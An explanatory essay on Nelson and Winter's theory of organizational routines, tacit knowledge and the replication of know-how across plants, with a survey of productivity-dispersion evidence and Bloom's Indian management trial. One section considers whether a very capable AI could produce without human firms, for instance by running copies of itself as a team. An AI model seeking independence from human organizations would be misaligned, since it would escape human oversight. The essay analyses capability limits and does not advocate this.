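# Organizational routines: know-how that no single member of a firm possesses, and what it means for AI

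## What is an organizational routine, and why does it bear on AI?

An organizational routine is a repeated pattern of coordinated activity by which an organization gets something done, such as assembling cars or carrying passengers between two airports. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter put the idea at the centre of their account of business firms in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). They argued that a firm's ability to produce lies largely in its routines, that each participant in a routine holds only a piece of it, and that no manual contains the whole. If they were right, a very capable artificial intelligence could still be unable to make what an ordinary factory makes.

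Suppose the whole workforce of a car plant leaves one evening, and equally able people who have never worked there arrive the next morning. The machines are in order, the parts bins are full and the manuals are complete. When a half-built car stops at a station, Nelson and Winter point out, it takes someone who knows the job to see it as a call for the particular steps they must perform. Instructions look like plain English, but their nouns stand for particular parts, customers and places in the plant, they omit where things are because everybody is assumed to know, and words like "promptly" and "too hot" have a local meaning. A task is due at ten o'clock on the last working day of the month, and nobody does it. The newcomers have all the ingredients of production and, in the manuals, the recipe, but they lack the coordination, which depends on each person reading the signals around them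 correctly and responding with the right piece of work.

### Routine, tacit knowledge and codification

Nelson and Winter admitted that they used the word "routine" loosely. In their book it can mean a repetitive pattern of activity in an entire organization, the skill of one person, or the smooth, uneventful running of either. Later writers mostly kept the word for groups and used "habits" and "skills" for individuals. Hodgson (2004), in *The Concept of a Routine*, also objected that the book uses the word both for a pattern of behaviour and for the capacity to produce it. He imagines a firm that works only from nine to five. If the routine were the behaviour, it would cease to exist every evening and reappear in the morning. Hodgson therefore defines a routine as a capacity that persists as long as the same people are able and disposed to work together again in the same setting. The definition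 at the head of this section treats a routine as a pattern. To account for Hodgson's point, it only needs to add that a firm still has the routine at night if its members can carry it out again the next day.

A routine in this sense can produce varied results. A restaurant cooks different dishes every evening as the orders change, and Becker, Lazaric and colleagues (2005), a group that includes Nelson and Winter, count this as the same routines at work in *Applying organizational routines in understanding organizational change*. A routine is also different from the official procedure, which Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, calls a "nominal routine" to distinguish it from what people actually repeat. The concept applies best to large organizations that supply visibly the same thing for years, and Nelson and Winter conceded that research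 laboratories and consulting firms "do not fit neatly" into it. A finding about car plants may therefore not hold for a laboratory.

The departed workers could not have explained some of what they knew, even if the newcomers had telephoned to ask. Tacit knowledge is knowledge shown in doing something that the doer cannot fully put into words. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher of science, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", as the essay *tacit knowledge* (2020) quotes him. People usually leave out the first "can". His standard example is a cyclist, who keeps his balance without being able to say how and may even have a wrong theory of it. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, accepted that a motion study can identify many of the muscular acts involved. But the cyclist knew how to ride before anyone made the study, and a beginner who masters the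 separate acts must still find the knack of combining them for himself.

Nelson and Winter give several reasons why skills are hard to put into words. A tennis serve is over too quickly for anyone to talk the player through it. Performers also rely on conditions and principles they have never noticed. For example, most swimmers don't know that they stay afloat by keeping extra air in their lungs. And a description that tries to include every detail and every relation between the details becomes incoherent. How much people can put into words depends on the skill and on how much effort they make. Algebra is easier to convey in words than carpentry, and carpentry is easier than gymnastics. With a strong enough incentive, people can articulate a surprising amount. In a few emergencies, people on the ground have talked an untrained passenger through landing a small plane by radio. Nelson and Winter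 thought that in most situations, whether somebody could in principle articulate a piece of knowledge matters less than whether doing so is worth the effort.

Polanyi wrote about individuals, and Nelson and Winter applied his idea to firms by treating a routine as the organizational counterpart of a skill. The analogy can mislead, because a firm may have no written account of a practice that its workers could describe. Winter (2001), in *Toward an Evolutionary Theory of Production*, distinguishes several kinds of unwritten detail at a work site. Workers could describe many of these details, but their colleagues and managers do not know them. Workers keep other details secret because they make the job easier or break the official rules. Others are tacit, and people learned some of these without being aware of it. An outsider who could question every worker and get honest answers would learn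 many of these details, but not the tacit ones.

Codification means putting know-how into a form, such as manuals, software or data, that others can use without help from the people who have it. The anthropologist Julian Orr's study of Xerox copier technicians, which Winter summarizes, shows how far codification gets in practice. Most repairs were easy because the company's documentation covered them, the technicians had seen the fault often, or both. For rarer faults, the technicians relied on stories they told one another about ambiguous machines. The people who wrote the documentation did not understand the technicians' work, and management seems not even to have recognized that keeping the customer happy was a large and difficult part of it.

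Two firms can follow the same document and still work differently. Becker and colleagues cite research finding that when French and German companies adopted ISO 9000, an international quality standard, the French ones reproduced their existing lines of authority while the German ones gave skilled workers more autonomy. They also describe a small food company where writing the practices down changed the traditional way of working and provoked resistance. A codified routine may thus differ from the one somebody set out to record.

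### The blueprint view of production

The economics that Nelson and Winter had learned left almost no room for such matters. In a textbook a firm's technology is a mathematical function. The English economist Philip Wicksteed wrote it down in 1894 as P = f(a, b, c, …), where P is the product and a, b and c are quantities of land, labour and other inputs. Later economists tightened the meaning, so that f came to stand for the *largest* output obtainable from given inputs in the existing state of technical knowledge. For a firm that buys a single input x at price r and sells its output at price p, the whole problem is then to choose the x that maximizes

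p · f(x) − r · x.

The problem leaves out how anyone gets output f(x) from inputs x. Sune Carlson remarked in 1939, in a passage Winter quotes, that the technical side is already solved by the definition of the production function.

In the 1950s Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu made the scheme more general. They described the firm's knowledge as a set of pairs (x, q), where x is now a list of inputs and q a list of outputs that the firm knows how to make from them. Economists often pictured this set as a book of blueprints, from which the firm picks the most profitable technique at current prices. The firm can use any technique in the book immediately and cannot use any other. The model therefore has no way to represent a method that the firm only half knows or could probably get to work after a few months of trying.

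The view also implies that doubling the inputs doubles the output. This follows from additivity, the assumption that if the firm can make q₁ from x₁ and q₂ from x₂, it can make q₁ + q₂ from x₁ + x₂. If the two plans are the same, the firm can make 2q from 2x. In the common-sense version, which the economist Frank Hahn called "unassailable", two identical entrepreneurs who set up two identical plants with identical workforces will together produce twice as much as one.

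Winter accepts the addition but objects to the word "identical". The second plant must occupy a different site and employ different people, and the managers who order it do not know many of the details that make the first one work. A firm does not use up its knowledge by applying it in a second place, but getting the knowledge there may still be expensive. Because the theory treats workers of one type as interchangeable, it implies that the know-how of an experienced team resides "someplace outside of the team".

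Defenders of the textbook could accept most of these facts about skill and keep their theory. Fritz Machlup argued in 1946 that a businessman is like a driver overtaking a truck. The driver takes speeds and distances into account without measuring or calculating anything, and a theorist may fairly represent his judgement as a calculation. Nelson and Winter liked the comparison but drew the opposite lesson from it. Drivers are skilled compared with other drivers, on the kind of roads they learned on, and this falls short of the best possible driving. An American in England, for example, may steer right to avoid oncoming traffic. Decades later, Winter still credited the textbook theory with taking self-interest seriously and providing convenient tools for tracing its effects, so their criticism was not a wholesale dismissal.

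### Where the 1982 book came from

Nelson and Winter worked together at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, from 1959 to 1961 and again in the later 1960s. Nelson had written on invention and economic growth. In his doctoral thesis at Yale, Winter had examined Milton Friedman's argument that competition weeds out firms that fail to maximize profit, and found that it depended on assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. Both were dissatisfied with theories of growth that relied heavily on technical change but did little to explain it. In their book, they set out to explain how firms learn to produce things, how that knowledge changes, and how industries and economies change with it. From James March and Herbert Simon's *Organizations* (1958) and Richard Cyert and March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), they took the observation that large firms set prices and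 output mostly by standard operating procedures, without working out the best choice each time. They took their account of skill from Polanyi. They also drew on Joseph Schumpeter, who had described an economy of settled habits that innovators disrupt. Winter recalls that the project began in 1969, when he and Nelson tried unsuccessfully to turn one of his working papers into an article. The book was published in 1982.

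### The argument about AI and two replies to it

These ideas provide the premises for an argument about artificial intelligence, though they were not developed with it in mind. An AI system could reason better than any living engineer and have read everything in print about cars. It would then have the recipe, very likely a better one than the plant's own manuals contain. It would still lack what the newcomers lacked on their first morning, and it could not deduce this knowledge, because what "too hot" means in a particular plant depends on the plant's history and does not follow from physics. The knowledge is spread among thousands of people, who have not recorded most of it and cannot put some of it into words. Greater intelligence would let the system draw more conclusions from the information it has, but the missing information is in other people's practice, so intelligence alone would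 not give it the ability to produce.

The system could buy a car, but it would then depend on the firm that sells the car. To do without that firm, it would have to learn as the workers did, by building cars, and at the pace of the production line. The same would be true of the firms that make its chips and supply its electricity. On this argument, even a very capable AI would need human organizations for a long time, whatever its aims. The closest claim in the literature on routines is Winter's remark that what a group of human specialists has mastered "cannot be contested by any individual mind but only by another experienced group".

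Nelson and Winter held that a large production process may be beyond the ability of any "chief engineer", however skilled, to guide, partly because the information involved may far exceed what one person can remember. A computer need not have that limit, but it still faces the other difficulty, that much of the information was never written down.

One reply is that an AI may not need the old organization, because people want the cars however they are made. An AI that designed its own plant could choose its own signals, and would never have to learn what "too hot" meant in somebody else's. This works only if the old practices are dispensable, and outsiders can misjudge that. Winter describes how the priests of Bali's water temples had for centuries allocated irrigation water among hundreds of rice-farming communities, until the government promoted modern methods in the early 1970s. Productivity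 rose briefly and then collapsed under pests and water shortages. The temple system had been balancing water sharing against pest control, which is easier when neighbouring farms plant and harvest together. The case does not count wholly against the reply, because an outside scholar, the anthropologist J. Stephen Lansing, worked out by systematic comparison what the temples were achieving. His research eventually led the government to reverse its policy.

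The other reply is that production does take a team, but the team could be made up of copies of one AI. Human colleagues have separate memories and interests, and sooner or later they leave. Copies would start with the same knowledge and could pass records to one another in full, so a thousand of them might fill a thousand posts without the misunderstandings of a new team's first morning. But Winter traces a team's knowledge to shared practice, in which people learn to respond to one another's cues. He concludes that a proper description of a worker would have to record whom he has worked with as well as what he has done. A thousand newly trained copies would never have built a car together. They might predict one another well enough to skip most of the practice, or they might diverge as soon as they took up different posts and have to learn to work together much as people do.

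## How can a firm know how to do what none of its members knows how to do?

Shared practice matters so much in Nelson and Winter's theory because they think people can coordinate their work when each member knows only one job, including how to recognize when to do it. A firm can then produce something that no member understands as a whole, provided that the members' pieces of knowledge fit together. In their 1982 book, the chapter *Skills* deals with individuals, and the next chapter extends the analysis to organizations.

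### From separate jobs to a finished product

Nelson and Winter define an organization member as someone who can accomplish something alone. A production worker can put together a subassembly if the parts are in the bin and the lights are on, without needing anyone else to act at the same moment. A member's repertoire is the set of things that member could do in suitable conditions. Most of it goes unused, and some of it may go unnoticed by the firm for years. A lathe operator makes a few specific parts, could make many others, and may also know how to drive a truck or cook bacon and eggs.

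To know a job, a member must be able to perform its tasks and know which one to perform and when. Members learn the latter from messages. Nelson and Winter use "message" broadly, to include an order from a superior, a remark that something is running low, a whistle, a gauge reading, the clock at the start of the working day, and an invoice in the mail. Often nobody intends to send a message. For example, the half-built car at a station is a message that other workers produce just by doing their own jobs.

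A new employee can see and hear the messages but learns the firm's own dialect only by working there. After interpreting a message, a member picks a task from the repertoire and performs it. Performing the task changes someone else's surroundings, and that change serves as a new message. Information circulates inside the firm in this way, and clocks and customers' orders keep it circulating.

The newcomers in the imaginary car plant had the ingredients and the recipe but lacked this coordination. A made-up example gives an idea of how demanding it is. Suppose that ten members each have five possible actions at a given moment. Together they could act in

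5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

different ways. Suppose also that only one of these combinations moves the product forward. Ten strangers who had mastered all fifty actions, but did not know what any of the cues meant, would have about one chance in ten million of guessing it. Ten experienced members arrive at it without searching, because each of them connects a familiar cue with one of five actions. None of them has to know the whole combination.

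The same arithmetic shows how easily coordination fails. If each member reads the cue correctly nine times out of ten, and their mistakes are independent, all ten will be right only about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). If each is right 99 per cent of the time, all ten will be right about 90 per cent of the time. Coordination fails less often in real work, since several combinations may be good enough and people correct one another's mistakes.

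Managers can plan work that they could not do themselves. Nelson and Winter distinguish knowing how to do something from knowing how to get it done. Somebody with poor eyesight can get new glasses without understanding optics, but it helps to know which kind of specialist to look for. Likewise, a manager can put "ship to warehouses" in a plan without knowing how the shipping department does it. That phrase is enough as long as the new product resembles the old one. If the new product is more sensitive to vibration or heat, somebody has to find out how the department actually handles shipments, and perhaps change the method or the product.

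### Remembering by doing

Nelson and Winter claim that organizations "remember by doing", much as a pianist keeps a piece in memory by playing it. In a firm that does today what it did yesterday, members need to remember only the jobs they are doing, and no one has to be able to describe the whole procedure. Once people exercise a routine regularly, the blueprints may be useful only as a reference when the routine breaks down. The records firms keep do matter, but writing everything down costs money, and members already practice the routine at no extra cost as they do their daily work.

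With this kind of memory, a large firm can divide a very complicated performance among many people who act at the same time. It has much more trouble doing many different things at different times, because each member must then retain rarely used skills and remember what rarely used signals mean. A skill used briefly every year or two becomes rusty, and when one person lapses, colleagues also face a situation they have not met before. Firms can hold drills, but these are expensive and never quite match real conditions.

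Nelson and Winter concede that most of an organization's information resides in its members' memories, and they see "substantial truth" in the proposition that its knowledge reduces to theirs. But they object that a person's knowledge is useful only in a setting. Part of that setting is physical. A fire destroys information as well as property, because people lose the familiar surroundings they relied on to know what to do. Files and computers are also part of the setting, but the most important part is what other people know. When a worker on the ground signals a crane operator to lower the hook a little more, the signal works only because the operator can interpret it and run the crane. If the operator leaves and the replacement uses different signals, the worker on the ground can no longer get the hook lowered, despite having forgotten nothing.

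A firm can know what none of its members knows in the sense that each member holds a piece of the know-how, and what each piece accomplishes depends on the others. This does not require a mind separate from those of the members. The members must also be willing to act on the messages they understand, which Nelson and Winter explain by a truce among people with different interests.

### Templates, replication and imitation

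Even in its original plant, a routine changes unless people work to keep it the same. Machines wear out, materials vary and people leave. Sometimes the person who leaves was the only one who knew what to do when a particular machine started to vibrate too much. The successor has to work much of this out from whatever clues remain, while colleagues in neighbouring jobs may redefine the vacant one in their own favour. The job ends up somewhat different, and Nelson and Winter, borrowing from biology, call this a mutation of the routine. They expect most undirected mutations to be harmful, as in organisms, because many parts depend closely on one another and a change that looks like an improvement from one position may cause trouble elsewhere.

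Copying the routine in a second plant is a larger version of the same problem. A firm copying a routine from its own plant has a template, a working example that people can inspect whenever the copy goes wrong. Copying a routine with access to its template is called replication. The firm can replicate the routine one job at a time. For each job that involves important unwritten knowledge, a newcomer watches or trains with the present holder, or the holder moves to the new plant and leaves a trained successor behind. If these individual copies are accurate enough, the jobs in the new plant will fit together because they fitted together in the old one. A firm can therefore reproduce a system too large for anyone to comprehend. This method also keeps the expense down, since an old plant can usually spare a few experienced people, who may save the new plant a great deal of learning.

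The second plant still tends to differ from the first. Some employees have skills that took years to learn. Others are good at their work but can't teach it well, or would rather not reveal how easy the job is and which shortcuts they take. The personnel department cannot recruit people who will get along exactly as the first group did. The firm may not mind, because the second plant only needs to be about as efficient as the first.

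Nelson and Winter quote Polanyi on what can go wrong. He had watched a newly imported machine for blowing light bulbs in Hungary fail for a whole year to produce a single flawless bulb, while an identical machine was working in Germany. The story is good evidence that identical equipment is not enough, but it is weaker evidence for tacit skill in particular, because Polanyi does not say what was wrong in the lines they quote. The operators may have lacked a knack that the Germans had, but the glass or the gas supply could also have been different.

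Nelson and Winter use "imitation" to mean trying to match another firm's results without its cooperation and without access to the template, the original operation that the imitator would otherwise consult when the copy goes wrong. If a new product merely combines standard components in a new way, a competitor can copy it by taking it apart, and sometimes a vague rumour about it is enough. If production depends on a great deal of local and tacit knowledge, even the original firm may struggle to repeat it. Between these extremes, imitators use the same methods as a firm replicating its own operation where they can, for instance by hiring away the employees it would have sent to a new plant, and solve the remaining problems themselves. They also know that a solution exists, which gives them a reason to persist where an inventor might give up. Nelson and Winter remark that an imitator with very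 few clues might as well be called an innovator.

### Three limits on a single learner

These chapters contain three reasons why one learner, human or artificial, might lack a firm's know-how. There may be too much of it for one learner to hold (the storage limit), nobody may have recorded it or shown it to the learner (the access limit), or it may consist of what people expect of one another (the matching limit). Nelson and Winter do not separate or name these reasons, but the distinction is useful because the limits may not affect people and machines equally.

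Nelson and Winter write that the information implicit in a smoothly running routine "may dwarf the capacity of an individual human memory". The physicist César Hidalgo later used the same idea in *Why Information Grows* (2015) to define the "personbyte", the most knowledge and know-how that one person can carry. Any product that needs more than one personbyte needs a team. His equivalent for firms is the "firmbyte", which, according to the CFA Institute's review of the book, marks the point at which a firm does better to work with another firm than to develop everything itself.

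Research on expertise suggests how much of a firm's know-how one person could hold. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist whose work on organizations influenced Nelson and Winter, reviewed this research in *Bounded Rationality and Organizational Learning* (1989). A world-class expert holds some 50,000 familiar units of knowledge, a figure Simon considered correct to within a factor of ten or so, and acquiring them takes at least ten years of full-time effort. A product that required 500,000 such units would take ten of these experts, or one person working for a century. These limits are human ones that a computer need not share, so the storage limit, and with it the personbyte, is a poor reason to think that an AI would need a team.

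The access limit comes from the passage on imitation, where outsiders cannot see into the plant and have no access to the template. A larger memory does not give them that access. They have to get inside, hire people who were there, or learn by trial and error. An AI company faces the same choice as a rival manufacturer, though it may be able to learn more from each clue. The limit also applies inside a firm, to the extent that workers cannot put what they do into words.

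The crane operator's signal illustrates the corresponding limit. A learner could record every signal on the site and the response to it, and would then know the convention, but could use it only with a partner who followed the same one. The convention is arbitrary, since another gesture would work as well if both people adopted it. A new team can therefore establish its own conventions without recovering the old ones, but this takes practice.

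Easing one limit may not ease another. A rival that hires away one key employee eases the access limit, but it may still gain less than it expected because the employee's knowledge was adapted to colleagues who stayed behind.

### Does the knowledge really belong to the firm?

Simon insisted that all learning takes place inside individual human heads. On his view, an organization can learn only when its members learn or when it takes in new members who know something it did not. He thought it dangerous to say that a firm "knows" something without specifying who knows it, because the knowledge may not be available where a decision has to be made.

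Simon's position is close to Nelson and Winter's, although it sounds like a flat contradiction. He added that learning in organizations is very much social, that people in each role depend on others to perform the surrounding roles appropriately, and that chemists are right to talk about molecules although molecules consist of quarks. He also described an experiment that would show a pattern persisting after the people who carry it out have been replaced. Two groups of five perform a task in which they must share information. In one group everybody communicates through a coordinator, and in the other each person communicates only with two neighbours. After thorough training, the experimenter lets everyone talk to everyone, but under time pressure both groups should keep to their habits. The experimenter then swaps one member of the first group for one of the second, waits a few rounds, and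 repeats this until the groups have exchanged all their members. Simon predicted that each group would still communicate in its original way. He believed that somebody had run the experiment but could not find the reference.

The remaining disagreement is about whether a list of what each member knows would fully describe the firm's ability. It might, if the list included what each person expects the others to do. But someone who hired these people one at a time and placed them among strangers would not acquire the ability.

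The management scholars Teppo Felin and Nicolai Foss pressed the individualist case harder in *Organizational Routines* (2004). They accept that routines exist but argue that social scientists should explain collective patterns by the actions and interactions of individuals, which the literature on routines has failed to do. Writers have used the word to cover habits, strategies, memories and incentives, so a routine is hard to distinguish from the organization itself. After two decades, researchers had no agreed way to measure routines and, as Winter himself acknowledged, no good account of where they come from. A firm may also do well simply because able people choose to join it. Promising scientists, for example, have good reason to pick the best laboratory, which may then get credit for what they could already do.

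Felin and Foss also object that Nelson and Winter move from individual skill to organizational routine by metaphor. This objection is fair to the part of the book that calls routines the skills of an organization, but less fair to the account of repertoires and messages, which describes only individuals responding to what they see and hear. That account doesn't explain how members come to agree on what the cues mean, so the complaint about origins stands. Testing the point about self-selection requires evidence on how the same people perform in different firms, and on how a firm performs when its people change.

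Three years later, in the blog post *Routines or Practices?*, Foss (2007) granted that the notion of recurrent, coordinated patterns of action has some merit, though he thought that managers design more of them than the theory allows and that "practice" might be a better concept. In the comments, Joseph Mahoney asked why anyone should doubt that firms have routines and capabilities if nobody doubts that individuals have habits and skills. Jed Harris offered an explanation that starts from individuals. People act on what they expect others to do, and over time each person's expectations become stable given everybody else's. This would explain the crane signal without any collective mind, and why one person cannot replace it alone. Harris admitted that turning such ideas into rigorous models would take a huge amount of work.

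### Routines that change from within

A different criticism is that Nelson and Winter made routines too rigid. In *Organizational Routines as a Source of Continuous Change*, Martha Feldman (2000) describes the four years, and about 1,750 hours, she spent observing the student housing department of a large American state university. She had set out to study why routines stay the same, so she chose ones that people repeated every year, such as hiring, budgeting and moving students into the halls. Most of them were changing substantially. At first, job applicants had to apply separately to each residence hall, which held its own interviews and sent its own offer or rejection. By the end there was one application, a central screening and a single offer. People still applied, were screened and interviewed, and received an answer, so it was recognizably the same routine.

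Feldman traces such changes to the participants, who reflected on how things had gone the last time. No crisis or new technology was necessary. Sometimes the result had fallen short of what they wanted, and sometimes it had opened up a possibility they had not considered. Feldman and Pentland (2003) turned this into a theory in *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change*. They distinguish the "ostensive" aspect of a routine, its general pattern, from the "performative" aspect, what specific people do at specific times and places. In the housing department, the idea of how hiring works would be ostensive, and a particular round of interviews would be performative. People follow the pattern when they perform a routine, but what they do can also change it.

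Nelson and Winter allowed for change in routines. Feldman and Rafaeli (2002) count them among the scholars who compared routines to computer programs but noted that routines adapt or mutate. One example in their book is a repairman who fixes a machine in the usual way and then mentions that the fault has become common since the supplier started using aluminium in the part. His remark may lead the firm to operate the machine differently or to replace it. Nelson and Winter thus disagree with Feldman mainly about how often routines change. They expected controls and fear of conflict to hold most routines in place. Feldman's observations are evidence against this for office work in which people have discretion, but she deliberately avoided batch production, and routines on a line that makes hand tools may well change less.

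If Feldman is right, copying is harder in one respect, because a manual or an AI system's record of how a department worked will gradually go out of date even if it was perfect when it was made. Her findings are consistent with the claim that the know-how is spread among many people. Those who improved the hiring routine could do so because they had taken part in it.

Research laboratories are hard to fit into this account. Nelson and Winter point out that a firm with sales of $100 million can decide to spend 4 per cent of that on research, and will almost certainly be able to acquire a building, a director and some scientists. These arrangements can be routine, and so can the scientists' characteristic ways of attacking a problem, but the findings remain unpredictable. Laboratories also differ from factories in where their knowledge comes from. According to Simon, a laboratory's staff get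 only a tiny fraction of their new knowledge from their own experiments. Most of it comes from research done elsewhere, much of which they read in journals. An AI system that had read the journals would therefore have less left to discover about a laboratory's work than about a lamp factory's, although laboratory work also involves tacit skills.

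## Do firms with the same equipment differ in lasting ways?

If much of what a firm can do depends on routines that outsiders cannot easily see or copy, two factories with similar machines and workforces should often produce different amounts, and the difference should last for years. In the blueprint view, both factories could use the best known technique, so neither should lag for long. Economists can test both predictions because statistical agencies now let them study individual plants' records. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson 2010), a survey of this research, reports "enormous and persistent measured productivity differences" even within narrow industries, though it is harder to establish that routines cause them.

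### Total factor productivity

Output per worker is a poor measure for this purpose, since a plant may score well on it just by having more machines. Economists therefore prefer total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to all measured inputs together. Cunningham, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *Dispersion in Dispersion*, calculate it in logarithms as

ln TFP = ln Q − a·ln K − b·ln L − c·ln M − d·ln E,

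where Q is output, K capital, L hours of labour, M materials and E energy. Each weight is that input's share of total cost in the industry, so a 10 per cent saving in something expensive counts for more than a 10 per cent saving in something cheap.

Two hypothetical plants use exactly the same inputs, but one makes 192 units a day and the other makes 100. The input terms cancel, so the gap in log TFP is ln 192 − ln 100 = 0.652. Raising e to that power converts the gap back into a ratio of about 1.92. If the weaker plant instead used 20 per cent fewer hours of labour than the better one, and labour made up 30 per cent of cost, the gap would shrink by 0.3 × ln(1/0.8), or 0.067, to 0.585. The better plant would then be about 1.8 times as productive.

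TFP is a residual that includes every influence on output except the quantities of the measured inputs, so Syverson calls it "in some ways a measure of our ignorance". Routines would show up in it, but so would better workers or a lucky location. TFP also counts capital by its money value, so two plants with "the same" capital may have quite different machines.

### The size of the gaps and how long they last

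Syverson used the 1977 US manufacturing census to compare plants at the 90th and 10th percentiles of productivity within each industry. The average gap in log total factor productivity was 0.651, so the more productive plant made almost twice as much from the same measured inputs. The gap had a standard deviation of 0.173 across industries, and in an industry one standard deviation above the average, the ratio would be about 2.3. The industries were narrowly defined. Syverson (2012), in *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences*, gives saw-blade manufacturing as an example.

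Gaps elsewhere are often larger. Fox and Smeets found an average ratio of 3.27 between the same two percentiles across eight Danish manufacturing and service industries. Syverson cites Hsieh and Klenow's *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India* (2009) for ratios of more than five to one in those two countries.

The US government has published its own figures on productivity gaps since 2019. The newest edition added shops to the existing data on factories, according to the Census Bureau's *Retail Sector Dispersion Statistics on Productivity (DiSP) Released* (2025). The shop figures cover only output per hour and end in 2017, while the factory figures cover 86 industries and run to 2021. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *A Joint Project* (2024), the average log TFP gap between the 75th and 25th percentiles grew from 0.462 in 1987, a ratio of about 1.6, to 0.532 in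 2021, a ratio of about 1.7. If larger plants count for more, the gap is smaller and has grown less, from 0.457 to 0.489.

*Job Tasks, Worker Skills, and Productivity* (Blackwood, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports a productivity ratio of nearly 2.9 between the 90th and 10th percentiles in the official data. The official industries are broader than Syverson's, so comparing this ratio with his 1.92 for 1977 does not show that the gap has widened. Some of the measured gap is between plants that make different products. The beverage industry, for example, includes makers of ice, soft drinks, beer and spirits, and in several years its 75th-percentile plant was about three times as productive as its 25th. In the industry that makes vehicle bodies and trailers, the same ratio was only 1.3 in 2021.

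Economists measure persistence by estimating how much of a plant's advantage in one year remains in the next. Syverson reports coefficients of 0.6 to 0.8. A plant with log TFP 0.30 above its industry's average this year should then be 0.18 to 0.24 above it next year. If the advantage kept shrinking at that rate, between 8 and 33 per cent of it would be left after five years. The advantage fades more slowly than one would expect if rivals could simply look up the better technique, but these figures don't suggest that it is permanent. The true persistence may be greater, because random errors in the data make a plant's measured position vary from year to year, and because some plants may have a lasting advantage that this simple calculation misses. Weaker plants also close more often, so the worst performers tend to leave the data.

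### Other explanations for the gaps

Most surveys record a plant's revenue and not how many units it made, so a firm with little competition can look more productive just by charging more for the same goods. Yet Syverson reports that productivity gaps between firms grow when researchers count physical output. Efficient producers tend to charge less, so revenue figures understate their advantage. Prices may still explain why a particular firm looks productive, and high prices may reflect better quality as well as market power.

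Hsieh and Klenow's work makes it harder to treat lasting productivity gaps as evidence of differences in know-how. In their model, a plant that earned unusually high revenue from its inputs would hire more labour and capital, produce more and have to lower its price, until its revenue per unit of input (revenue-based TFP) was no higher than any other plant's. Two plants with very different know-how could then have the same revenue-based TFP. On this reading, a lasting gap is evidence that something, such as regulation or a shortage of credit, keeps the better plant from growing. Hsieh and Klenow calculated that manufacturing TFP would be 30 to 50 per cent higher in China and 40 to 60 per cent higher in India if labour and capital were as well allocated as in the United States. In later lecture slides, Klenow (2022) suggests that poor allocation may account for roughly half of China's TFP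 gap with the United States and a third of India's.

Those shares apply to differences between countries, not to the gap between a good Indian plant and a bad one. Obstacles to growth and weak competition explain why an inefficient plant stays open, but not why it was inefficient to begin with. Competition could also affect efficiency directly, by forcing managers to attend to waste.

Errors in the data can look like real differences between plants. Rotemberg and White (2017) stress this about Hsieh and Klenow's method. Mark Bils, Klenow and Cian Ruane make a related point in the slides for their paper *Misallocation or Mismeasurement?*: a plant's average revenue per unit of input, which researchers observe, may differ from what it would earn on one more unit. But the Census Bureau also fills in missing answers with estimates, and Cunningham and colleagues cite studies suggesting that this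 makes plants look more alike than they are.

A plant may also use inputs that the surveys leave out. The US figures count buildings and equipment but omit intangible investment, such as spending to develop software or better working methods, so output from that spending appears as TFP. This only partly competes with routines as an explanation, since a firm that spends years getting a production line to run smoothly is investing in a routine.

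Worker quality is easier to test. Blackwood and colleagues matched about 333,000 yearly plant records from 2001 to 2020 with data on the workers' occupations. They first weighted each plant's hours by the national average wage for its mix of occupations, so an engineer's hour counted for more than a packer's. The average log productivity gap between the 75th and 25th percentiles was 0.456 both before and after this adjustment. They then allowed the relationship between workforce and productivity to vary by industry and to be nonlinear at the extremes, and found that occupations, tasks and skills together accounted for a "substantial" share of the gap.

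That result is hard to attribute to either workers' skill or the firm's routines. The data do not distinguish a very good welder from a mediocre one, so they may understate what able workers contribute. But a plant's mix of occupations also reflects how it has chosen to divide up the work, which is close to what Nelson and Winter meant by routines. Blackwood and colleagues do not claim to have shown cause and effect. Cunningham and colleagues found that a plant's size, age and location explain only a small fraction of the differences, and they did not try to divide the rest among management, worker quality, markups and other possible causes. Routines could therefore explain some of the gap, but its size does not show how much. Isolating their effect requires changing how a plant is run while keeping its workers and machines the same.

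### Management practices and the Indian trial

Since the 2000s, the economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen have run surveys in which interviewers score firms from one to five on practices such as tracking performance and setting targets. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2010) review this kind of research in *Does Management Matter* and note large differences between plants and a strong association between these practices and productivity. Researchers cannot tell from the scores which causes which, because a profitable firm can also afford better managers. The team therefore ran an experiment and published the results in *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013).

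The trial ran from 2008 to 2010 and covered 28 plants in 17 Indian firms that wove cotton cloth. Bloom and colleagues randomly assigned the plants to a treatment or control group. A large consulting company spent five months with the treatment plants, diagnosing their problems and then helping them carry out its recommendations. The control plants received only the diagnosis. The recommended practices included recording defects and machine downtime, controlling inventory and holding daily meetings about quality.

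Productivity in the treatment plants rose by 17 per cent in the first year. According to the Innovation Growth Lab, which collects trials of business and innovation policy, defects fell by about a third, inventory fell by about a sixth, and output rose by 9.4 per cent. Annual profit rose by about $325,000 per plant. The consultants charged a reduced fee for the project, but the work would have paid for itself within a year even at the normal price of about $250,000.

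A rise of 17 per cent is large for five months' work, but on a log scale it is only about a tenth of the gap between very good and very bad plants that it might help to explain. The rise is a log gain of 0.157, while the five-to-one spread reported for Indian industry is a log gap of 1.61. The comparison is rough, because the spread covers many industries and the control plants had also received some help.

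The trial is nevertheless evidence against a strong version of Nelson and Winter's thesis. The consultants had never worked in these plants, yet within months they installed practices, already widely used elsewhere, that made a measurable difference. J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, a summary by a research centre that specializes in randomized trials, suggests that firms had not heard of some of these practices and did not expect others to be profitable, though it calls the evidence speculative. If so, what the firms lacked was much more like information that can be written down than a tacit skill. Competition had not driven them out of business, which Bloom and colleagues attribute to managers' limited time, because it kept the better firms from expanding.

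The trial provides less evidence about the know-how that was already in the plants, because the consultants did not replace the weavers or learn their jobs. They worked on site with the staff's cooperation, adding ways of recording and discussing the work to a production process that was already running. Advice alone also had limits. According to the Innovation Growth Lab, the control firms, which got only the diagnosis, typically did not adopt the more complex practices, such as daily quality meetings or formally defined responsibilities.

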